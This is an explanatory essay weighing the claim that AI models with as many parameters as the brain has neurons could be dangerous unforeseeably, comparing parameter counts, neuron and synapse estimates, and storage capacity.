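# Could an AI model with as many parameters as the human brain has neurons be dangerous in ways its designers cannot foresee?

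## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the program on examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. The largest networks now have more parameters than a human brain has neurons. A recurring argument in AI safety is that a network of this size, trained on vast collections of text and images, may gain abilities its makers did not foresee, and that some of those abilities could do serious harm.

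The comparison became popular with GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave its size as 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. That is about twice the number of neurons in a human brain, usually estimated at roughly 86 billion. Early readers probably cared less about the model's size than about the abilities that came with it. After seeing a handful of worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate sentences, unscramble words or add three-digit numbers, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly could not do this.

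Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI then brought researchers together to discuss the model. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021) reports that participants were surprised that more data and computing alone had produced such behaviour, and that they found it hard to list all the model's possible uses and misuses. The workshop's summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), reports that several participants expected the trend to continue in far larger models.

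### Units, parameters, tokens and loss

A *unit* is the basic element of an artificial neural network. It receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Many engineers loosely call units "neurons", though strictly a neuron is a nerve cell.

A *parameter* is any number in the network that training adjusts. Nearly all parameters are the weights just described. The widest part of each GPT-3 layer has 49,152 units, each with 12,288 inputs and therefore 12,288 weights. Parameters outnumber units by thousands to one, and the size quoted for a model is its number of parameters.

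Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In models that also take images, a token can be a patch of an image. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and can take in 2,048 at once. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 60% of the mix, and a more selective set of web pages made up 22%. The rest came from English Wikipedia and two collections of books.

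*Training* repeats one operation many times. The program takes a stretch of text and computes, for each position, the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the right token more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which comes to a little under 100,000 rounds.

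The quantity that training lowers is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. One that received a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one that received a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Researchers often quote e raised to the power L, which they call perplexity. On a standard collection of newspaper text, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, against 35.8 for the best earlier model under the same conditions. GPT-3 was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to pick among 20 or 21 equally likely ones.

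Developers choose the training data, the size of the network and the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. The loss formula contains no term for translation or arithmetic, and the model learns such skills to the extent that they help with prediction. Much of the dispute about unforeseen abilities starts from this feature of training.

### Where the 175 billion comes from

A reader can calculate GPT-3's parameter count by hand from its published dimensions. The model is a transformer, a design that stacks many layers of the same form, and it has 96 layers. Each token passes through the stack as a list of 12,288 numbers. The length of this list is the model's width, d.

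Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It uses four square grids of weights, each d by d, which makes 4d² parameters. (GPT-3 divides attention among 96 "heads" of width 128, and 96 × 128 is again 12,288, so the grids do come out square.) The second part, the feedforward network, works on one token at a time. It expands the list to four times its width and shrinks it back, with one grid of d by 4d and another of 4d by d. That makes 8d² more. A layer therefore holds 12d² parameters, and the whole stack holds

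12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion.

The table that turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers adds about 0.6 billion parameters, since GPT-3 uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Smaller items, such as a table of positions in the text, bring the total to 174.6 billion, which OpenAI rounds to 175 billion.

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters upward, to see how performance changed with size, not to match the brain's neuron count. They chose each model's exact depth and width based on computational efficiency and how the model would be split across their processors.

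### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a *dense* model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters to process every token. Most very large models since then have been *mixture-of-experts* models, which replace the single feedforward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router selects only a few experts for each token. This lets developers add far more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token.

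The size of such a model can be measured by its *total parameters*, which are all those it stores, or its *active parameters*, which are those it uses for any one token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Its total is far above the number of neurons in the brain, while its active count is well below it.

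The design is older than GPT-3. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied a sparse version of it to language models, in networks with up to 137 billion parameters, more than the brain has neurons. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, lists Google's GShard from 2020 at more than 600 billion total parameters. GPT-3's record therefore held only among dense models, which is all Brown and colleagues claimed.

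Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has far more total parameters than active ones. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms both figures. Of the model's 93 layers, 92 contain experts, with 896 in each. If each expert has the three grids usual in current designs, at the card's dimensions of 3,584 by 3,072, it holds about 33 million parameters, and all the experts together hold about 2.72 trillion, almost the entire model. For each token, the router picks 16 experts per layer, which together hold about 49 billion parameters. The remaining active parameters belong to parts that every token uses, including the attention grids and two shared experts in each layer. Kimi K3 has more than thirty times as many total parameters as a brain has neurons, and about a fifth more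 active parameters than a brain has neurons.

### Model sizes in late 2026

The size of an open-weight model is public because anyone can download its parameters. Kimi K3 was the largest such model when it was released in July 2026. In October, Moonshot AI announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the weights to follow by November 4. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* put it at 3 trillion parameters, but Moonshot called it "3T-class", a term it had also used for K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The successor may therefore be no larger.

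Several other developers have passed one trillion parameters. Willison's *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models* gives the figures for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports the same total for LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). An earlier Moonshot model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), had reached one trillion the year before, after training on 15.5 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many as GPT-3.

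Many new models are much smaller than this. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a family of six models, five of which have far fewer parameters than the brain has neurons. These five include the smallest, a model for phones with 0.9 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion total parameters.

Most makers of closed models don't disclose their models' sizes, so only estimates are available. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* repeats an unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for the original GPT-4 and reports much lower estimates by the research group Epoch AI for two later models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* infers size from how fast a company serves a model and how much it charges.

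The analyst Alan D. Thompson summarises another method, which Bojie Li of the company Pine AI used in April 2026 to estimate the sizes of closed models. Li tested how many facts 89 open-weight models could recall, fitted a curve relating recall to size, and applied it to the closed models' recall. This gave an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

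| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | Brown and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | *Kimi K2* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Willison |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | no figure | Stanciuc |
| Largest K2-Horizon model (2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | *K2-Horizon* |
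| GPT-4o (closed) | about 200 billion | no figure | estimate by Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | about 400 billion | no figure | estimate by Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | about 9.7 trillion | no figure | estimate by Li, in Thompson |

### The five premises

People who make the argument seldom set it out in full. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. A model with as many parameters as the brain has neurons has a capacity comparable to the brain's.
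2. Capacity of that order, once developers fill it from broad data, yields ability across a wide range of tasks.
3. Some of these abilities arrive without the designers being able to anticipate them.
4. Some of the abilities that nobody anticipated are dangerous.
5. A dangerous ability can do harm before anyone has found and contained it.

It follows that such a model could be dangerous in ways its designers cannot foresee. The conclusion is only about what could happen, so a single ability that fits the last three premises would establish it.

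Only the first premise mentions the brain. Someone who thinks comparing parameters with neurons is meaningless can still accept the other four and have nearly the same worry about large models in general, without a special threshold at 86 billion parameters. The argument depends more on the third premise, because if designers could anticipate every ability, a large model might still be dangerous, but they could foresee the danger.

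### Who has advanced the argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote an early version of the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, in response to GPT-3. The hypothesis is that simple units and simple learning rules will produce intelligence, without intricate design, if they get enough computing power and varied enough experience.

Gwern also proposes a mechanism by which a network can gain an ability that nobody built in. A large network can represent many different ways of predicting the same text. Early in training, it relies on shallow ones, such as memorising particular sums. But text from the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, and eventually the most efficient way to predict them is to do the addition. Gwern extends this argument to the skill of learning a new task from a few examples, and then asks, "How do we predict what emerges when?" He answers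 that AI researchers cannot, because they have no coherent model of how progress in their field happens.

The essay also repeats a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who extrapolated from GPT-3 and concluded that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters. The number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's novel. That is about 25 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has, but less than twice as many as the more recent Kimi K3.

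A brain has to run on limited energy, grow from a limited set of genes and fit through a birth canal. In 2023, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that an artificial network escapes all of these constraints and can keep growing for as long as someone supplies the computing power. He concluded that people should not build extremely large digital brains and should cap scaling.

The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, follows the argument to its last premise. In *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, which uses figures from early 2024, PauseAI warns that larger models gain unexpected capabilities, and that these may include hacking or designing biological weapons. It adds that people sometimes discover such abilities long after training ends, and gives GPT-4 as an example. About 18 months after OpenAI finished training the model,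 researchers found that it could hack websites without human help. PauseAI compares parameters to synapses, the junctions between neurons, rather than to neurons themselves. It estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and so puts the models of early 2024 at around 1% of a brain. By that measure, even Kimi K3 reaches less than 3%.

People still make the argument, using newer parameter counts. In August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* ("A ten-trillion-parameter model is destined to be locked in a cage"), a commentary that discussed a rumour about GPT-6's size. The commentary predicted that the good and the evil such a model could do would both exceed human imagination.

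Critics of the argument reply that the near-term risks of large models are narrower and better understood. They point to misuse, biased output and high energy use, all of which Brown and colleagues discussed for GPT-3. Some add that talk of unimaginable future abilities distracts from these harms, which people can already study and regulate.

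## Counting neurons, synapses and parameters

The figure of 86 billion neurons, which makes the comparison with GPT-3 appealing, dates from 2009 and is based on four brains. Before that, textbooks usually gave 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes an informal 2007 survey in which most senior neuroscientists took that number as established, but none could name the original research. The closest thing to a measurement was from 1988, when Williams and Herrup added up partial counts and got 85 billion. Later figures for two of the brain's parts would have raised their total above 120 billion.

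### How to count the cells in a brain

Researchers had long counted brain cells by stereology, which involves cutting tissue into thin slices, counting the cells in small sampled volumes and scaling up to the whole. The method works well if the samples are large and numerous enough, but it takes a lot of work to apply to a whole human brain because neurons are packed far more tightly in some regions than in others.

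In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published an alternative called the isotropic fractionator, which eliminates the uneven packing by destroying the tissue. A researcher cuts the brain into its main parts, cuts those into small blocks, and grinds each block in detergent. The detergent dissolves the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, and each cell has one nucleus. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. The researcher then stains all the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, counts those in a few tiny drops under a microscope, and scales that count up to the full volume.

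That gives the total number of cells. To count the neurons, the researcher adds an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of nearly all neurons and no other brain cells, and measures the fraction of nuclei it marks. Suppose a block yields 20 millilitres of liquid with 2 million nuclei per millilitre, and the antibody marks 30% of them. The block contained 40 million cells, of which 12 million were neurons.

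The method misses a few types of neuron that lack NeuN, such as the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb, though *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these as too few to affect the totals. Grinding the tissue also destroys any record of where in a block a cell lay. But direct comparisons with careful stereology have produced similar totals, and the review *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) considers the method validated.

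In 2009, Herculano-Houzel's group applied it to the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of causes unrelated to the brain and had shown no cognitive impairment. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion.

### How firm is the number?

The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, accepts the counting method for the sake of argument and asks what four men's brains can tell us about everyone else's. The group had published only the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest count and the highest. For a sample of four, those figures are enough to work out the two missing counts. Goriely finds that the men had 78.82, 79.72, 90.30 and 95.40 billion neurons, so none was close to 86 billion.

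The standard way to express uncertainty about a mean is a 95% confidence interval,

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation, n the number of brains, and t a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains t is 3.182, so the margin is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion. The average for men could therefore lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The calculation assumes that neuron counts follow a bell curve, which four brains cannot confirm.

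Goriely found only one other whole-brain count by the same method, published by Lent's group in 2013. It covered five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment. Their neuron counts ranged from 62.1 to 72.1 billion, with a mean of 67.3 billion. The same formula gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the first interval.

The reason the groups differ so much is unclear. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling up the women's mean neuron count in proportion would bring it to about 79 billion. But among the five women, weight and neuron count showed no clear relation. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and one of the heaviest had the fewest. Goriely doubts that sex or age explains the gap, since there is no evidence that men's and women's brains of equal weight differ in neuron number, and people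 seem to lose few cortical neurons in healthy ageing. That leaves the possibility that different laboratories make different systematic errors. He concludes that the number of neurons in the human brain is not known.

Lent (2025) defended the estimate in a letter to the same journal, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stressing how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death, but also recommended caution in using such figures. Christopher von Bartheld, a specialist in cell counting, also replied. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he conceded that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but held that approximate ranges are still worth having.

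Goriely has the stronger statistical argument. "Around 86 billion" is a fair summary of the four men, but the average for all nine brains is about 76 billion, and the lower counts came from Lent's own laboratory. The dispute hardly matters for the comparison with language models, though, because GPT-3 has 1.8 parameters for every neuron in the brain with the most neurons and 2.8 for every neuron in the brain with the fewest.

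### Where the neurons are

The human brain's neurons are unevenly distributed. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain on which language, planning and conscious perception depend, makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only about 16 billion of its neurons, or 19%. Structures such as the brainstem have another 0.7 billion. The remaining 69 billion or so are in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny, densely packed granule cells.

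Even the number of neurons in the cortex is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists four counts. Two large stereological studies, of 111 and 94 brains, gave averages of 16.5 and 21 billion. The 2009 study of four men, which used the isotropic fractionator, gave 16.3 billion. A 2023 study of 43 brains used the same technique and gave 10.2 billion, more than a third lower, with individuals ranging twofold from 7.2 to 14.4 billion.

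### How many synapses?

Synapse counts are much rougher than neuron counts. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so researchers estimate the total from samples. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes a common method, which is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halve the result because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is correct only if the average includes both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and those where it sends them. If it includes only one of these, the result should not be halved, so an unclear definition can change the estimate by a factor of two.

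The average number of synapses per neuron is hard to estimate. A large pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, whereas a granule cell in the cerebellum receives only a few inputs. Each synapse joins two neurons, so the total is half the number of neurons multiplied by the average. For 86 billion neurons, that gives about 100 trillion synapses if the average is about 2,300, and ten times as many if it is about 23,000.

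Published figures span that whole range. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the number of dendritic spines in the human cortex at about 100 trillion. Most excitatory synapses form on these small bumps on a neuron's branches, so the figure is a rough minimum for the number of synapses in the cortex alone. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives roughly 330 trillion if the cortex has about half a litre of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of its synapses. Aberlin's *Special Delivery*, a piece for the magazine The Scientist, gives a quadrillion, or 1,000 trillion, for the whole brain.

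The 100 trillion figure that PauseAI and many others use is therefore at the low end, and it makes language models look closer to the brain than the other estimates would.

### Comparing like with like

A parameter sits on a connection between units, so its natural counterpart is a synapse. The units correspond to neurons. The popular comparison of parameters with neurons therefore matches two different kinds of things.

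GPT-3 has about 4.7 million units, counting only the widest part of each layer. Adding the outputs of the attention matrices and of the narrower half of the feedforward network brings the total to about 10.6 million. The human brain has thousands of times as many neurons on either count.

Kimi K3's published dimensions allow the same calculation. If the number of units in each expert is the smaller of its two listed dimensions, 3,072, all the experts together have about 253 million units, or 295 million if it is the larger. But the experts that process any one token have only about 5 million units in total, slightly more than GPT-3 has.

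The table takes 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for the brain, and the narrower count of units for GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters to neurons | Parameters to synapses | Units to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 570 | 1 to 18,000 |
| Kimi K3, whole model | 33 to 1 | 1 to 36 | 1 to 340 |
| Kimi K3, active per token | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 960 | 1 to 17,000 |

The models exceed the brain only in the first column, which compares a model's connections with the brain's cells. If the brain had a quadrillion synapses instead of 100 trillion, the gaps in the second column would be ten times wider, and GPT-3 would have one parameter for every 5,700 synapses.

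The mismatch is so large because artificial networks have relatively few units, each with very many connections. GPT-3 has about 37,000 parameters for each of its 4.7 million units, while the brain, at 100 trillion synapses, has about 1,200 synapses for each neuron. Comparing a model's parameters with the brain's neurons therefore makes the model seem much larger relative to the brain than comparing connections with connections or units with neurons.

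This undermines the first premise of the argument, that a model with as many parameters as the brain has neurons has a comparable capacity. When GPT-3 passed 86 billion parameters, it did not match the brain in any quantity that the two share. Someone could keep the premise by raising the threshold to 100 trillion parameters, as PauseAI in effect does. Even by Li's estimate, GPT-5.5 would then have only about a tenth of the parameters required. But a model can surprise people before it reaches that threshold. GPT-3's abilities surprised researchers when it had fewer than one parameter for every 500 synapses in the brain.

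### Do more neurons make an animal more intelligent?

The comparison also depends on neuron count being a good measure of what a brain can do. Biologists can test this by comparing species, and the African elephant appears to be a counterexample. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the right half of one adult male's brain, then doubled the result. They estimated 257 billion neurons in the whole brain, three times the human figure, so elephants should be far more intelligent than people if the total were what mattered.

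However, 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum. Mammals typically have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, but this elephant had 45. The researchers suspect that the extra cells control the trunk, a boneless limb that can bend in almost any direction and has a very sensitive tip. The elephant's cortex had about twice the mass of a human one but only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number. From this they argue that human abilities reflect the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain.

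It is a reasonable reply, but it revises Herculano-Houzel's earlier proposal that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracks cognitive ability best. On that measure, the elephant would outscore humans by about three to one. In her favour, she had predicted before the count that the elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than ours. The idea also handles some cases that brain size gets wrong. Primate brains have more neurons per gram than rodent brains, and a capuchin monkey, with a 52-gram brain, behaves far more flexibly than a capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain.

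Whales are a harder test because estimates of their cortical neurons vary between studies. Using stereology, *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain* put the minke whale's cortex at 12.8 billion neurons, not far below the human average. Other stereological work gave the pilot whale more than 37 billion. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) reported that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. Applying the paper's average neuron density to its figure for grey matter mass gives about 43 billion. If these numbers are right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons either, and the reply fails.

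In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) counted neurons by dissolving half of a minke whale's brain. They found 3.2 billion in the cortex, a quarter of the earlier figure, and 54 billion in the cerebellum. They predict only 4.7 billion cortical neurons for the killer whale, based on how neuron numbers grow with brain mass in related animals. They attribute the earlier high counts to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000, and they calculate that its average sampling frame contained less than one neuron. Both methods gave broadly similar numbers for the much more common non-neuronal cells, as one would expect if sparse sampling caused the high neuron counts.

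Their complaint about Ridgway and colleagues is also partly right. The outermost layer of a whale's cortex is thick and has almost no neurons, so a simple average over the layers overstates the density, and the killer whale figure is such an average. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because if the sparse layer filled a third of the cortex and the other layers split the rest equally, the total would still be about 35 billion. The remaining gap would have to come from the choice of sites, since Ridgway and colleagues sampled only four, or from one of the counting methods.

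The low count looks more credible, because it covers the whole cortex and agrees with results for related species. But it comes from a single animal, and Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis was at stake, co-wrote the study. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, gives an intermediate range of 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for large-brained species such as whales and elephants, not far below its 12 to 16 billion for humans.

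If the low whale counts are correct, ranking species by cortical neurons puts humans first, great apes next, and elephants and whales somewhere between apes and monkeys, which is at least plausible. The ranking is less plausible lower down. In the comparison that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues publish, a giraffe and a rhesus monkey both have 1.7 billion cortical neurons. Rhesus monkeys are macaques and giraffes are hoofed animals, yet Herculano-Houzel herself used the greater flexibility of macaques over hoofed animals such as cows and horses to argue that brain size misleads. Near the top, the lowest human count in the 2023 series, 7.2 billion, is slightly below the 7.4 billion that Pittella cites for a chimpanzee. One chimpanzee and one unusual person are weak evidence, but if both counts are sound, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself distinguish the two species.

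Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, so the hypothesis has to cover the whole pallium, the larger division of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. Birds then provide some of the best evidence for it. Crows and parrots are among the most capable birds, and their small brains are very densely packed with neurons. A raven's whole brain has about 2.2 billion neurons and a blue-and-yellow macaw's about 3.1 billion, more than many mammals with far larger brains. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues put macaws in the same range of pallial neuron counts as macaques, baboons and the minke whale, whose brain weighs 2.7 kilograms.

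Any such ranking assumes that one neuron can process about as much information as another, an assumption the same paper treats with caution. Cortical neurons in the minke whale have shorter, less branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) and fewer spines than those of the giraffe, a relative with a much smaller brain. The whale's neurons may also spend much of their energy on producing heat. A whale and a baboon with similar numbers of cortical neurons could therefore differ greatly in how much information those neurons can process.

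## Whether a parameter does the work of a neuron or a synapse

If a whale's neuron may process less information than a baboon's, a neuron may differ even more from a parameter in an AI model. Counting neurons and parameters cannot show how much they differ, so researchers have tried to compare brains and computers in other ways. They have copied a neuron with artificial units, estimated how much a synapse can store, and calculated how many operations per second it would take to do what the brain does.

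### Copying one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to find out how many artificial units it takes to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. Neuroscientists cannot record everything that enters and leaves a living neuron, so the team used a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the cell's branches into short segments, each with its own ion channels, and calculates how the voltage changes along them. The researchers fed random trains of spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, into synapses all over the simulated cell and recorded when it fired. They then trained an artificial network to predict from the same input, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire.

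They first tried the procedure on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook simplification that adds up its inputs, which fade over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A single unit copied it almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was much harder to copy. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed at all the widths and depths the team tried. A convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it did not, this network assigned a higher probability of firing to the first about 99% of the time.

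In the version the team published in 2021, the successful networks had five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four to be enough. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reports that most of these networks had about 1,000 units, while ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, gives 600 to 900.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only if the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on what its neighbours are doing. When the team removed these receptors' contribution from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units could copy the cell. The answer also depends on how exact the copy has to be. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers in 2003, but the studies of that time copied a neuron's average firing rate, not the timing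 of single spikes.

Human neurons may be harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a modelled human cell can produce about 25 separate local spikes in its branches at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. Some human branches also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single standard artificial unit cannot do this, because if each input alone pushes its sum over a threshold, both together push it further over.

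At 1,000 units per neuron, imitating the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take 16 trillion units, more than three million times as many as GPT-3 has. But the number of units needed to imitate neurons need not equal the amount of useful computing that neurons do. Beniaguev and his colleagues call their measure an upper bound because a much smaller network might exist that their training failed to find. London told Quanta that one extremely wide layer might also work, and that nobody knows how much complexity an extra layer represents. However, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out in the same article that the study compares its network with a simulated neuron, and a real neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out.

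The difficulty of imitation also depends on which system is imitating the other. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers in an instant, while a person with 86 billion neurons needs several minutes and a pencil. That doesn't make the calculator equivalent to billions of neurons. Similarly, a neuron's exact response to random input may be a poor guide to what it contributes to thought.

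The closest counterpart of a parameter is still the synapse, even if a neuron is far more elaborate than a unit. Beniaguev and colleagues explain that only the weights in the copy's first layer, where the input arrives, correspond to synapses that experience can change. The weights in the later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell, so the experiment does not make one neuron equivalent to thousands of parameters.

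### Bits per synapse and bits per parameter

A synapse that can take on more distinguishable strengths can store more information. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated the number of distinguishable strengths by comparing pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories. In each pair, the same nerve fibre had formed both synapses on the same branch of a neuron. The signals on either side had therefore been the same for both synapses throughout their history, so if experience sets the strength of a synapse, the two should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain controls that strength.

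The team reconstructed a block of tissue about six thousandths of a millimetre across from electron microscope images of thin slices, and added material from two more rats. They measured the heads of the dendritic spines on which the synapses sit, because a bigger head goes with a stronger synapse. In 17 matched pairs, the two heads were nearly the same size, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Across all the spines, the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of sizes that fit into that range while remaining distinguishable is

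N = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26,

where z, about 1.01, sets how far neighbouring sizes may overlap. At this setting an observer can tell which of two neighbouring sizes a spine belongs to 69% of the time. A choice among 26 possibilities carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

Bartol and colleagues call 26 sizes a minimum, since measurement errors may hide finer control. But 17 pairs from one region of the rat brain are a small sample for estimating a figure for human brains, and taking the logarithm of 26 overstates how much a synapse stores on average if some sizes are rarer than others. The brain also can't read out a strength this precisely from one spike. Synapses often fail to pass a signal on, and the team calculated that averaging out this one source of noise would take at least two to twenty minutes at one spike per second.

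Researchers can measure how much a language model stores directly by controlling its training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose the details at random, so the amount of information in each biography is known exactly. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, and a university drawn from 300 carries a little over 8. The six details total about 47 bits, and the place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. They wrote the details into English sentences, trained models of many sizes on them and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did.

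The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Width, depth and design made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Mixture-of-experts models stored only about 1.3 times less than dense ones, though they used under 9% of their parameters for each token. Storage therefore follows a model's total parameter count much more closely than its active parameter count.

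In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens instead of facts. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits for a string of 64 tokens. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of closed models from the facts they know, reports that such findings range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

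The totals follow by multiplication.

| System | Connections | Bits per connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, facts | 175 billion | 2 | 350 billion bits (44 gigabytes) |
| GPT-3, random strings | 175 billion | 3.6 | 630 billion bits (79 gigabytes) |
| Kimi K3, random strings | 2.8 trillion | 3.6 | 10 trillion bits (1.3 terabytes) |
| Human brain | 100 trillion | 4.7 | 470 trillion bits (59 terabytes) |

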